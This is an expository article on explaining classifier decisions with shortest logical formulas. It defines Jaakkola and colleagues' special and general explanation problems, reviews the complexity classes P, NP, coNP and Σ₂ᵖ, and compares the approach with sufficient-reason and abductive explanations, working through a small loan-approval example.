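# Explaining classifier decisions with short logical formulas: definitions and computational complexity

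## Background: classifiers as formulas, and how hardness is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse. Developers usually produce classifiers by fitting them to past cases, and the result is often too large or complicated for anyone to read. An applicant who is refused may still ask why. Researchers in logic-based explanation treat this as a mathematical question. They represent the classifier as a logical formula, define an explanation as a second formula that guarantees the same decision, and look for the shortest such explanation.

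An answer to the applicant has to be true of the classifier. If the bank cites a negative balance, but the classifier approves other people with negative balances, then the balance alone does not account for the refusal. Marques-Silva's (2022) survey, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, mentions an explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one. It attributes such failures to popular methods that offer no guarantees, including LIME, SHAP and Anchors. The answer also has to be short enough to use. A description of the entire classifier would be true, but it would not help any applicant. Shortening a true answer can make it false, so these two requirements compete.

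### Formulas, inputs and size

Suppose that every feature of an input is either true or false. In propositional logic, each feature has a symbol, such as p or q, and formulas combine these symbols using ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or", which also allows both). An assignment makes each symbol true or false, usually written 1 and 0. Every formula is true or false under a given assignment, so it acts as a classifier whose input is the assignment and whose decision is the formula's value.

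Jaakkola (2023), in *Explaining classifiers and data via propositional logic*, gives an example from real lending data. The German credit data set describes 1,000 people by 68 attributes and labels each as a risky or a safe borrower. A computer search for short formulas that fit the data found this one:

¬(negative balance ∧ above-median loan duration) ∨ managerial job

The formula is false only for people who have a negative balance, want a longer loan than the median, and do not work at managerial level. It misclassified 27% of the test cases, compared with 24% for neural networks. To turn a number such as loan duration into a yes-or-no feature, someone picks a threshold, here the median, and checks whether the number exceeds it.

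Another formula from the same talk will serve as the running example:

φ = p ∧ (q ∨ ¬r)

To give the letters a meaning, let p stand for "has a steady income", q for "has a guarantor" and r for "missed a payment last year". Then φ approves people with a steady income who also have a guarantor or a clean payment record. Three features allow eight inputs:

| p | q | r | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | accepted |
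| 1 | 1 | 0 | accepted |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | rejected |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | accepted |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | rejected |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | rejected |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | rejected |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | rejected |

Two of these inputs will come back repeatedly: (p,q,r) = (1,1,0), which φ accepts, and (1,0,1), which φ rejects.

A literal is a symbol or its negation, so p and ¬r are literals. A clause is a disjunction of literals, such as q ∨ ¬r, and a term is a conjunction of literals, such as p ∧ ¬r. A formula is in conjunctive normal form (CNF) if it is a conjunction of clauses, and in disjunctive normal form (DNF) if it is a disjunction of terms. The running example is in CNF, with the clauses p and q ∨ ¬r.

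One formula entails another when every assignment that makes the first true also makes the second true. For instance, φ entails p, since φ accepts nobody without a steady income, but p does not entail φ, because (1,0,1) makes p true and φ false. Two formulas are equivalent if they entail each other, which means they are true under exactly the same assignments. Multiplying out the bracket in φ gives an equivalent DNF, (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬r).

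Equivalent formulas can differ in length, so length needs an exact definition. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability via Short Formulas*, define the size of a formula as the number of occurrences of symbols, negations and binary connectives (∧ and ∨), not counting brackets. φ has three symbols, one ∧, one ∨ and one ¬, so its size is 6. The DNF version has four symbols, three binary connectives and one negation, so its size is 8. Some authors count only literals, which gives φ a size of 3.

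Equivalent formulas can differ exponentially in size. The CNF (p₁ ∨ q₁) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ∨ qₙ) has n clauses, but any equivalent DNF needs at least 2ⁿ terms, one for each way of picking one symbol from every clause. With 30 clauses, that is more than a billion terms.

### Trees, forests and networks

Every classifier with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output is equivalent to some formula. One can construct such a formula by listing the accepted inputs, describing each by a term and joining the terms with ∨. This can take up to 2ⁿ terms for n features, so the useful question is whether a particular kind of classifier has a reasonably short formula.

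A decision tree tests one feature at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a decision. A tree for φ could test p first and reject if it is false, then test q and accept if it is true, and finally test r and accept if it is false. Each path to an accepting leaf is a term, here p ∧ q and p ∧ ¬q ∧ ¬r, and the disjunction of these terms is a DNF for the tree. Negating each rejecting path gives a clause, and the conjunction of these clauses is a CNF for the tree, since an input is accepted exactly when it follows no rejecting path.

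A random forest is a collection of decision trees that decides by majority vote. With three trees T₁, T₂ and T₃, the formula is (T₁ ∧ T₂) ∨ (T₁ ∧ T₃) ∨ (T₂ ∧ T₃). Listing every possible majority is infeasible for hundreds of trees, but there are other formulas for majority whose size is only polynomial in the number of trees.

Neural networks are harder to write as formulas. In the simplest kind, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. A single unit can compute φ, because the inequality 2p + q − r ≥ 2 holds for exactly the three accepted inputs in the table. In a deep network, units take the outputs of other units as inputs. The formula has to repeat a unit once for each unit that uses its output, so it can become far longer than a description of the network. Jaakkola and colleagues do not require a network to be written as a formula,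 because their definitions apply to anything that has a set of inputs, a rule for computing outputs and a measure of size. They list neural networks among the examples.

### One decision or the whole classifier

The refused applicant wants to understand one decision, while a regulator who suspects the bank of discrimination may want to understand how the classifier treats everybody. Jaakkola and colleagues call finding the shortest explanation of a single decision the special explanation problem, and finding the shortest explanation of the whole classifier the general explanation problem.

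An explanation of the whole classifier must be equivalent to it, but can sometimes be much smaller. For example, ¬¬(p ∧ p) has size 5 and is equivalent to p, which has size 1. No formula smaller than φ is equivalent to it. The value of φ depends on all three features, so any equivalent formula contains at least three symbols and two connectives to join them. It also needs a negation, because without one, changing r from false to true could never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Its size is therefore at least 6, which is the size of φ. An explanation of one decision can be smaller because it doesn't have to cover inputs that have little in common with the applicant's.

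### Four classes of questions

Finding such explanations requires answering questions about formulas. We can always do this by trying every assignment, but n features allow 2ⁿ assignments. With the 68 features in the credit data, a machine that checked a billion assignments per second would need more than nine thousand years. Complexity theory studies when a faster method exists. It sorts yes-or-no problems into classes by how the work grows with the length of the input.

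The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length. Evaluating a formula on a given assignment is in P.

A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, but a satisfying assignment proves a yes answer, and anyone can check it by evaluating the formula. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.

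A formula is valid if every assignment makes it true. A single assignment that makes the formula false proves that it is not valid, so "no" answers have short proofs. Problems with this property form the class coNP. Entailment is one of them, since A entails B exactly when ¬A ∨ B is valid. Checking that a proposed explanation guarantees the bank's decision for all inputs is therefore a coNP question in general.

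Satisfiability or validity is easier to check for some kinds of formulas. A CNF is valid exactly when every clause contains some symbol together with its negation, because any other clause can be made false by making all its literals false. A program can check this in a single pass, so validity of CNFs is in P. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for satisfiability of CNFs. For DNFs, satisfiability is easy and validity is hard.

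The class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p") combines a search with a validity check. Divide the symbols of a formula θ into two groups and ask: is there a choice of values for the first group after which θ is true whatever values the second group takes? In symbols, this is the question whether

∃p₁ … ∃pₙ ∀q₁ … ∀qₘ θ

holds. For the formula p ∨ q, with p to choose and q left open, the answer is yes: make p true. For (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q), which is true when exactly one of the two symbols is, the answer is no. The formula is satisfiable, but whichever value one chooses for p, giving q the same value makes it false.

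Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP and is one level above them in a series of complexity classes called the polynomial hierarchy. It seems harder than NP because, even with the chosen values as evidence for a yes answer, checking that answer means solving a validity problem, for which no fast general method is known.

### Reductions and completeness

Researchers compare the hardness of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

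Colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match reduces to satisfiability. The formula has three symbols per country, one for each colour. Each country has a clause requiring at least one of its colours, and each border has three clauses forbidding the two neighbours to share red, green or blue. For neighbours A and B, the clause for red is ¬red_A ∨ ¬red_B. A map with 20 countries and 45 borders becomes a CNF with 155 clauses, which is satisfiable exactly when the map has such a colouring.

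A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Satisfiability is NP-complete, validity is coNP-complete, and the "is there a choice" question above is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. To show that a new problem is hard, it is enough to reduce one known hard problem to it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, adds the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. That problem, map colouring, satisfiability and tens of thousands of others all reduce to each other, so either all have fast algorithms or none does.

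Whether P equals NP is still an open question in early December 2026. If they are equal, the polynomial hierarchy collapses into P, so every problem in Σ₂ᵖ has a polynomial-time algorithm. Few experts expect this. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts the probability that P and NP differ at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Completeness is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem has no fast general algorithm.

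In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-found algorithms for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for CNFs with at most three literals per clause. These algorithms refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst-case time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number n of symbols. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). This grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than every polynomial, so it does not settle whether P equals NP.

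### Hard in the worst case

All these classes measure the worst case. A problem counts as hard if no algorithm is fast on every input, even if the inputs people meet in practice are easy. For satisfiability, the difference between the worst case and practice is very large. According to Marques-Silva, modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of symbols and tens of millions of clauses. They use conflict-driven clause learning, in which the solver turns each dead end of its search into a new clause that rules out similar dead ends. Fortnow predicts, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will beat this technique in practice.

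Proving that an answer is the best possible can still take a lot of computation, even for a single input. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer* recounts the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of length 855,597 in March 2003. Proving that no shorter route existed took other researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. Finding the shortest explanation of a decision likewise requires finding a short explanation and proving that no shorter one exists. But even checking that a candidate is an explanation can be a coNP problem, whereas a route is easy to check.

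## A general definition of explanation by shortest formula

Jaakkola and colleagues state their problems for any system with inputs, outputs and a measure of size. They call such a system a logic, in a much wider sense than usual, and define it as a tuple (M, F, v, m):

- M is a set of models. A model is an input, such as one loan applicant.
- F is a set of formulas. It contains the classifiers and also the candidate explanations.
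- v is the valuation. For a model s and a formula φ, it gives a value v(s, φ) from some set V, for instance "true" or "false".
- m is the complexity measure. It gives each formula φ a natural number m(φ), for instance its size.

The "formulas" can be programs, Turing machines, automata or neural networks. The table shows one way to fill in the four parts for some of these. For automata and networks, other measures would work equally well.

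| Kind of classifier | M | F | v(s, φ) | m(φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | assignments | propositional formulas | truth value of φ under s | formula size |
| Programs | items of data | programs | output of φ on s | length of the program |
| Finite automata | strings | automata | accept or reject | number of states |
| Neural networks | lists of feature values | networks | class that φ outputs for s | number of connections |

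Even the models can be formulas. In a proof system, for example, v(s, φ) could record whether φ is provable from s.

### The four problems

Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent, written φ ≡ ψ, if v(s, φ) = v(s, ψ) for every model s. (The 2022 preprint mistakenly compares two models across all formulas, but the problems require comparing two formulas across all models.) The four problems are as follows.

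- General explanation problem: given φ, find a formula ψ with ψ ≡ φ and the smallest possible m(ψ).
- Special explanation problem: given a model s, a formula φ and a value b, output an error if v(s, φ) ≠ b. Otherwise find a formula ψ with the smallest possible m(ψ) such that (1) v(s, ψ) = b, and (2) for every model s′, if v(s′, ψ) = b then v(s′, φ) = b.
- General explainability problem: given φ and a number k, is there a formula ψ with ψ ≡ φ and m(ψ) ≤ k?
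- Special explainability problem: given s, φ, b and k, is there a formula ψ with m(ψ) ≤ k that satisfies (1) and (2)?

The yes-or-no versions let us place the problems in complexity classes. In the July 2025 journal version, Jaakkola and colleagues use "local" instead of "special" for the same problem. "Local" is the field's usual word for explanations of a single decision.

Both explanation problems have a solution except in the error case. The classifier φ is equivalent to itself and satisfies (1) and (2), so each problem has at least one candidate. Since formula sizes are natural numbers, there is always a shortest candidate. Any formula equivalent to φ also satisfies (1) and (2), so the shortest explanation of one decision is never longer than the shortest explanation of the whole classifier.

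### What each condition rules out

In the running example φ = p ∧ (q ∨ ¬r), p stands for a steady income, q for a guarantor and r for a missed payment. For the accepted input (1,1,0), the shortest explanation is p ∧ q, which has size 3. It meets condition (1) because the applicant has a steady income and a guarantor, and condition (2) because φ accepts everyone who has both.

Without condition (2), any formula that is true of the applicant would count as an explanation, and the shortest would always be a single symbol. The bank could cite the guarantor alone, although φ rejects two of the four possible applicants with a guarantor. If the application form also asked about car ownership, "owns a car" would explain the acceptance of every accepted car owner, even though φ does not use that feature.

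Without condition (1), the explanation need not be true of the applicant. The input (1,0,0) has a steady income, no guarantor and no missed payment. Its shortest explanation under both conditions is p ∧ ¬r, of size 4. If we drop (1), p ∧ q is shorter and still guarantees acceptance, so the bank would cite a guarantor the applicant does not have. Everyone whom φ accepts would get the same explanation, because only (1) refers to the applicant. The explanation could even be a contradiction. Suppose a classifier accepts only people who have all of ten features, p₁ ∧ … ∧ p₁₀, which has size 19. The contradiction p₁ ∧ ¬p₁ has only size 4, and it satisfies (2) because it is never true.

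### Explaining a rejection

When b is "false", condition (1) requires that ψ be false of the applicant. Condition (2) requires that φ be false whenever ψ is, which means that φ entails ψ. So ψ is a requirement that this applicant fails and that everyone accepted by φ meets.

For the rejected input (1,0,1), the shortest such requirement is q ∨ ¬r, meaning a guarantor or a clean payment record. This applicant has neither. Jaakkola's talk instead gives ¬q ∧ r, which describes the applicant's shortcoming. Since that formula is true of the applicant, it does not strictly satisfy the conditions, but its negation, q ∨ ¬r, does. The difference matters little here because both formulas have size 4 and mention the same features.

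In other cases the choice does matter. Let the classifier be p ∧ ¬r, and let the applicant have no steady income and a missed payment. The shortest requirement is p, with size 1, since ¬r has size 2. The shortest description of a shortcoming is r, with size 1, since ¬p has size 2. The explanation is therefore the missing income under the first convention and the missed payment under the second, only because the negation falls in a different place.

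### Why is this polynomial positive at 4?

The fact to explain is often that a value lies in some range rather than that it is exactly b. Jaakkola and colleagues therefore allow a set B of values in place of b. Condition (1) becomes v(s, ψ) ∈ B, and condition (2) becomes the requirement that whenever v(s′, ψ) is in B, so is v(s′, φ).

Their example has nothing to do with truth values. The models are the integers, the formulas are polynomials in x with integer coefficients, and v evaluates a polynomial at an integer. The measure m counts occurrences of x, constants, additions and multiplications. Consider

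x⁵ − 2x⁴ − x³ − 5x² − 2x − 3.

At x = 4 its value is 1024 − 512 − 64 − 80 − 8 − 3 = 357. The shortest explanation of why it is positive there is x − 3.

This is because the polynomial factors as (x − 3)(x² + 1)(x² + x + 1). The product of the last two factors is x⁴ + x³ + 2x² + x + 1. Multiplying this product by x gives x⁵ + x⁴ + 2x³ + x² + x, and subtracting three times the product then gives the original polynomial. Both x² + 1 and x² + x + 1 = (x + ½)² + ¾ are always positive, so the polynomial has the same sign as x − 3. Condition (1) holds because 4 − 3 = 1 is positive, and condition (2) holds because the polynomial is positive whenever x − 3 is.

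The measure of x − 3 is 3, because it contains one x, one constant (−3) and one addition. No polynomial with a smaller measure works. The polynomial x fails (2) because it is positive at 1, where the original has the value −12. A positive constant fails (2) for the same reason, and any other constant fails (1). No polynomial has measure 2, because an addition or multiplication needs two operands.

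The set B is essential here, because a question about a very specific value can get an answer that only identifies the input. If we ask instead why the value is exactly 357, the shortest explanation is x + 353. It equals 357 only at x = 4, so both conditions hold, but we learn only that x is 4.

### Tolerance, running time and a second language

Jaakkola and colleagues extend the definition in three more ways, one of which adds a tolerance ε when there is a distance between values. For example, if a classifier outputs credit scores and we want to explain a score of 700 with a tolerance of 10, both conditions concern scores from 690 to 710. The guarantee still has to hold for every possible applicant.

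In the general problem, ψ only has to be within a distance ε of φ, as measured by a distance d between formulas. Two different formulas may be at distance zero, since they may be equivalent. For example, d could be the share of inputs on which two formulas disagree. Here the tolerance does permit exceptions. The formula p disagrees with the running example on one of the eight inputs, the rejected applicant (1,0,1), so with ε = 1/8 the explanation of the whole classifier shrinks from size 6 to size 1.

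The measure may also depend on the model. For programs, m(s, ψ) could be the time ψ takes to run on s, so the best explanation would be the one that runs fastest for this applicant.

Finally, the explanation can be in a different language from the classifier, as when a small decision tree explains a neural network. The two languages only need to have the same inputs and the same values. In *Explaining with Short Boolean Formulas in Practice*, Kuusisto and Janhunen (2023) describe their project as using formulas of various logics to explain objects that may be formulas, logic programs, neural networks or automata.

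With two languages, there may be no explanation, because the classifier itself is no longer among the candidates. Suppose explanations may use ∧ and ∨ but not ¬, and we want to explain why the running example accepts (1,0,0). A formula without negation that is true at (1,0,0) stays true when r changes from 0 to 1. But φ rejects (1,0,1), so every candidate violates condition (2).

A language can also be too expressive. If explanations are programs that may call the bank's own model as a library function, then "refuse whomever the model refuses" satisfies both conditions in one line. To exclude it, m must also count the code that a program calls. But the definition puts no restriction on m. If m assigned 0 to every formula, every classifier would be its own best explanation. Conditions (1) and (2) ensure that an explanation is true, but only the choice of F and m can make it simple. Whether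 formula size is the right measure for human readers is a separate question.

### When nobody can check the guarantee

Condition (2) is about every model, and there may be infinitely many. If F contains all programs, no algorithm can decide in general whether the condition holds. This is true even if F contains only the programs that halt on every input.

To see why, we can take any program Q that needs no input and build a second program P from it. On input n, P simulates Q for n steps, then outputs 0 if Q has stopped by then and 1 if it has not. P always finishes, and on input 0 it outputs 1. The program "output 1 whatever the input" is a candidate explanation of that output. It satisfies condition (1), and it satisfies condition (2) exactly when P outputs 1 for every n, which means that Q never stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it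 stops, so no algorithm can decide condition (2) either.

Looking directly for the shortest explanation runs into the same problem. In a programming language where "output 1" is shorter than any other program that outputs 1 on input 0, "output 1" is the shortest explanation exactly when Q never stops. A method for finding shortest explanations would therefore also solve Turing's problem.

The same difficulty arises for polynomials in several variables. Let q be such a polynomial with integer coefficients, and suppose we want to explain why q² is positive at some point where q is not zero. The constant 1 is an explanation exactly when q is nonzero at every integer point. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for every q.

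The definition specifies what an explanation is but gives no method for finding one. Whether a method exists depends on M and F. For finite automata, a standard algorithm checks whether one automaton accepts only strings that another accepts, even though there are infinitely many strings. If M is finite and we can compute v, we can check condition (2) by going through all the models. This is true of propositional logic, where the difficulty is the amount of computation.

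### Two other ways to put explanation into logic

Jaakkola and colleagues define an explanation as a formula of the same general kind as the classifier, but they state outside the logic that the formula explains a decision. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) introduces a language in which that claim can itself be written as a formula. The language is a modal logic, meaning that it has operators for necessity and possibility. If X is a set of features, [X]α means that α holds for every input that agrees with the current one on the features in X. The symbol t(c) means that the classifier's decision is c. So [X]t(c) means that the current values of the features in X guarantee the decision c, whatever values the other features take.

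Their example is Alice, who is employed, is not male and rents a flat in the city centre. The classifier accepts loan applicants who are employed and are either male or own property, so it rejects her. If X contains gender and ownership, [X]t(rejected) is true, because the classifier rejects everyone who is neither male nor an owner. If X contains only one of the two features, it is false, because the classifier accepts employed women who own property and employed men who rent. Liu and Lorini therefore call ¬male ∧ ¬owner an abductive explanation. An abductive explanation is a conjunction of literals that is true of the input and guarantees the decision, but no longer guarantees it if we remove any literal. In the special explanation problem, the answer would be the requirement male ∨ owner, which Alice does not meet.

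This framework doesn't measure size and requires only that no literal is superfluous, so an abductive explanation need not be the shortest. The same language can also express other properties of a decision, such as whether it is biased against a protected group. Liu and Lorini also allow infinitely many features, in which case an explanation may not exist. They describe a classifier that accepts the input on which every feature is true and rejects every input that differs from it in exactly one feature. A conjunction can mention only finitely many features, so it cannot explain the acceptance, because changing any one feature it omits leads to a rejection. No propositional formula computes this classifier, since a formula also mentions only finitely many features.

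*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) takes a different approach and leaves the choice of question to the user. It introduces FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic, a language for asking questions about a classifier. Its variables stand for partial inputs, in which some features may have the value ⊥, for "undefined". There are two basic predicates. POS(x) says that x is a complete input and that the classifier accepts it. The other, x ⊆ y, says that y agrees with x wherever x is defined. In an example with seven features, of which the fifth is having children and the sixth is being married, the query

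∃x (POS(x) ∧ (⊥,⊥,⊥,⊥,0,1,⊥) ⊆ x)

asks whether the bank's model would accept any married applicant without children.

FOIL can also define explanations. A partial input y is a sufficient reason for the decision on x if y ⊆ x and the classifier gives every completion of y the same result as x. In the running example, (1,1,⊥) is a sufficient reason for accepting (1,1,0), because φ accepts both (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). A longer query defines the subset-minimal sufficient reasons, which are no longer sufficient if any more of their features are made undefined.

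But FOIL cannot express that a sufficient reason is the smallest one, even for decision trees, as Arenas, Barceló and colleagues proved in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2024). They also found that, for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some FOIL query about decision trees is hard for that level. To express smallest reasons, they added a predicate that compares how many features two partial inputs leave undefined. Comparing these counts is different from comparing formula sizes. For the input (1,1,0), the reasons (1,1,⊥) and (1,⊥,0) each leave one feature undefined, so they tie, but the corresponding formulas are p ∧ q and p ∧ ¬r, and the first is shorter by one negation.

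## The special explanation problem in propositional logic

In propositional logic, the special explanation problem allows any formula as an explanation, however deeply nested. Jaakkola and colleagues proved that there is always a shortest explanation that is a conjunction of the input's feature values, or the negation of such a conjunction if the decision is a rejection. Finding a shortest formula therefore means choosing as few features as possible.

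### Explanations as interpolants

Let σ be the conjunction of all the literals that describe the input. For (p,q,r) = (1,1,0), σ is p ∧ q ∧ ¬r. Only one assignment makes σ true, namely the input itself, so a formula ψ is true of the input exactly when σ entails ψ. This turns both conditions of the problem into entailments. If the classifier φ accepts the input, ψ is an explanation exactly when

σ ⊨ ψ and ψ ⊨ φ,

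where ⊨ means "entails". A formula that lies between two others in this way is an interpolant, so the task is to find the shortest interpolant between σ and φ.

For a rejection, ψ is a requirement that this applicant fails and all accepted applicants meet, so the task is to find the shortest interpolant between φ and ¬σ:

φ ⊨ ψ and ψ ⊨ ¬σ.

An interpolant for an acceptance must be true of the input and false of every input that φ rejects. Its value on the other accepted inputs is free. The running example φ = p ∧ (q ∨ ¬r) accepts (1,1,0) and two other inputs, so up to equivalence the acceptance of (1,1,0) has 2² = 4 explanations:

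| Other inputs that make ψ true | Shortest way to write ψ | Size |
|---|---|---|
| none | p ∧ q ∧ ¬r | 6 |
| (1,1,1) | p ∧ q | 3 |
| (1,0,0) | p ∧ ¬r | 4 |
| both | p ∧ (q ∨ ¬r) | 6 |

By the same count, a classifier that accepts a thousand inputs has 2⁹⁹⁹ explanations for each acceptance, too many to find the shortest by listing them.

### Why the input's own literals are enough

Three of the four explanations in the table are subconjunctions of σ. The fourth contains an "or", which only makes an explanation of an acceptance longer. Suppose such an explanation contains α ∨ β outside any negation. On the given input, at least one of α and β has the same truth value as α ∨ β. Replacing α ∨ β with that one gives a shorter formula that is still true of the input. The new formula entails the old one, so it still guarantees acceptance. This shortens p ∧ (q ∨ ¬r) to p ∧ q.

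This argument does not account for negations, which also count towards size. Any conjunction of literals needs at most one negation, because ¬q ∧ ¬r is equivalent to ¬(q ∨ r) by De Morgan's law. Jaakkola and colleagues used this fact when they proved the lemma that if φ accepts the input, then some subconjunction of σ, written with at most one negation, is a shortest explanation. The proof starts with an arbitrary shortest explanation θ and constructs a subconjunction χ that is no longer than θ.

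1. Let χ consist of the literals of σ whose symbols occur in θ. Any assignment that makes χ true agrees with the input on every symbol in θ, so it makes θ true as well. Hence χ entails θ, and θ entails φ. Since χ is also true of the input, it is an explanation.
2. Each of these symbols occurs once in χ and at least once in θ. A formula with k occurrences of symbols has k − 1 binary connectives, so χ has no more symbols and no more binary connectives than θ.
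3. If θ contains a negation, χ is no longer than θ, because χ needs at most one.
4. If θ contains no negation, then changing a symbol from false to true can never make θ false. So θ is true whenever the positive literals of χ are, whatever values the other symbols take. The positive literals alone are therefore an explanation. (There is at least one, since a formula without negations is false when all its symbols are false.) If χ also had negative literals, dropping them would give an explanation shorter than θ, which is impossible. So χ has no negation either.

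Step 1 of the original proof expands θ into a DNF in which every term contains every symbol of θ. Exactly one term is true of the input, and that term is the same χ.

For a rejection, the proof is the same with "and" and "or" exchanged. The result is a clause whose literals are all false of the applicant, which makes it the negation of a subconjunction.

### What a literal costs

A subconjunction with n literals has n symbols, n − 1 binary connectives and at most one negation, so its size is 2n − 1 or 2n. One with n + 1 literals has size at least 2n + 1, so an explanation with fewer literals is always shorter. The negation affects only the comparison between explanations with the same number of literals. An explanation of an acceptance needs the negation if it uses a feature that is false of the applicant, and an explanation of a rejection needs it if it uses a feature that is true of the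 applicant.

Merging the negations can change which explanation is shorter. The formula ¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c has size 8, while a ∧ b ∧ c ∧ d has size 7. Merging the negations in the first formula gives the equivalent formula ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c), which has size 6.

The tie-break is only a convention. *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions* (2026), which concerns shortening whole formulas, gives each symbol a weight and does not count negations or binary connectives. If all weights are 1, p ∧ q and p ∧ ¬r both have size 2, so neither is preferred.

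The lemma also makes the search much smaller. The German credit data has 68 features, so each applicant has only 52,462 subconjunctions of one, two or three literals. A program could try them all, although each check can be hard.

### The running example, solved

The accepted input (1,1,0) has the literals p, q and ¬r. None of them guarantees acceptance alone, because φ rejects (1,0,1), which has p, and (0,1,0), which has both q and ¬r. The input (0,1,0) also rules out the pair q ∧ ¬r. The other two pairs, p ∧ q and p ∧ ¬r, both guarantee acceptance, and p ∧ q is shorter because it needs no negation.

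For the rejected input (1,0,1), the candidates are clauses made from the literals it makes false, ¬p, q and ¬r. Every input that φ accepts must satisfy the clause. The accepted input (1,1,1) violates ¬p, ¬r and ¬p ∨ ¬r, and (1,0,0), also accepted, violates q and ¬p ∨ q. The shortest remaining clause is q ∨ ¬r, of size 4.

This clause is the negation of the subconjunction ¬q ∧ r, the formula in Jaakkola's talk. The talk states the lemma for both kinds of decision together and says that the explanation is "essentially" a subconjunction, but for rejections it is the negation of one.

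### Sufficient reasons and their other names

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the decision. By the lemma, a shortest explanation always corresponds to a sufficient reason with as few literals as possible. Before Jaakkola and colleagues proved this, other researchers had already been studying sufficient reasons from which nothing can be removed, under several names.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called them PI-explanations. "PI" stands for prime implicant, a term that entails a formula but stops entailing it if we remove any of its literals. They translated their classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features, into decision diagrams before explaining them.

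*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) arrives at the same definition from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. Here the observation is the classifier's decision, and the hypotheses are the input's feature values. The method works for any model that a constraint solver can reason about, and the paper applies it to neural networks.

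Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons". They use this name only for minimal sets, whereas the definition in FOIL, the query language for classifiers, does not require minimality. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, treat "PI-explanation", "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason" as names for the same notion. So does Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, who adds that the first two were defined independently and that "abductive explanation" is now the more common name.

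The table lists these minimal sets for every input of the running example, next to the answer to the special explanation problem.

| Input (p,q,r) | Decision | Sufficient reasons from which nothing can be removed | Shortest explanation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | accepted | p ∧ q | p ∧ q | 3 |
| (1,1,0) | accepted | p ∧ q; p ∧ ¬r | p ∧ q | 3 |
| (1,0,0) | accepted | p ∧ ¬r | p ∧ ¬r | 4 |
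| (1,0,1) | rejected | ¬q ∧ r | q ∨ ¬r | 4 |
| (0,1,1) | rejected | ¬p | p | 1 |
| (0,1,0) | rejected | ¬p | p | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | rejected | ¬p; ¬q ∧ r | p | 1 |
| (0,0,0) | rejected | ¬p | p | 1 |

Jaakkola and colleagues point out that a PI-explanation is a set of features by definition, whereas in the special explanation problem this form follows from a theorem about propositional logic. In richer languages such as first-order logic, the two approaches resemble each other less. They also differ within propositional logic. For the input (0,0,1), both ¬p and ¬q ∧ r are PI-explanations of the rejection, but only ¬p leads to a shortest explanation.

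### Subset-minimal and minimum

A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if we cannot remove anything from it, and minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer literals. Every minimum sufficient reason is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal one can be far from minimum. Consider the classifier

x₀ ∨ (x₁ ∧ … ∧ xₙ)

on the input where every feature is true. It has two subset-minimal sufficient reasons, x₀ alone and x₁ ∧ … ∧ xₙ. Their sizes are 1 and 2n − 1, so for n = 30 one explanation has size 1 and the other 59. The long one has no superfluous part, since removing any of its literals destroys the guarantee. To get from it to the short one, we would have to discard all its literals and add one it does not contain.

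Ignatiev and colleagues give a simple algorithm for finding a subset-minimal reason. It starts with all the literals of the input and considers them one at a time, removing a literal if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. For m literals this takes m checks.

One pass is enough because adding literals to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. A literal that the algorithm could not remove earlier cannot become removable later, when fewer literals are left. For the same reason, we can verify that a set is subset-minimal by trying to remove each literal separately, without checking all its subsets, as Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) observe in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*.

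The result depends on the order in which the algorithm considers the literals. In the example, if it starts with x₀, it removes x₀, because the other n literals guarantee the decision, and then has to keep all n. If it starts with any other literal, it removes that one, and then has to keep x₀ and can remove the rest. A program that considers the features in numerical order would return the explanation of size 59.

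No comparable shortcut is known for finding a minimum reason. Ignatiev and colleagues note that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so they regard subset-minimal explanations as the more practical goal.

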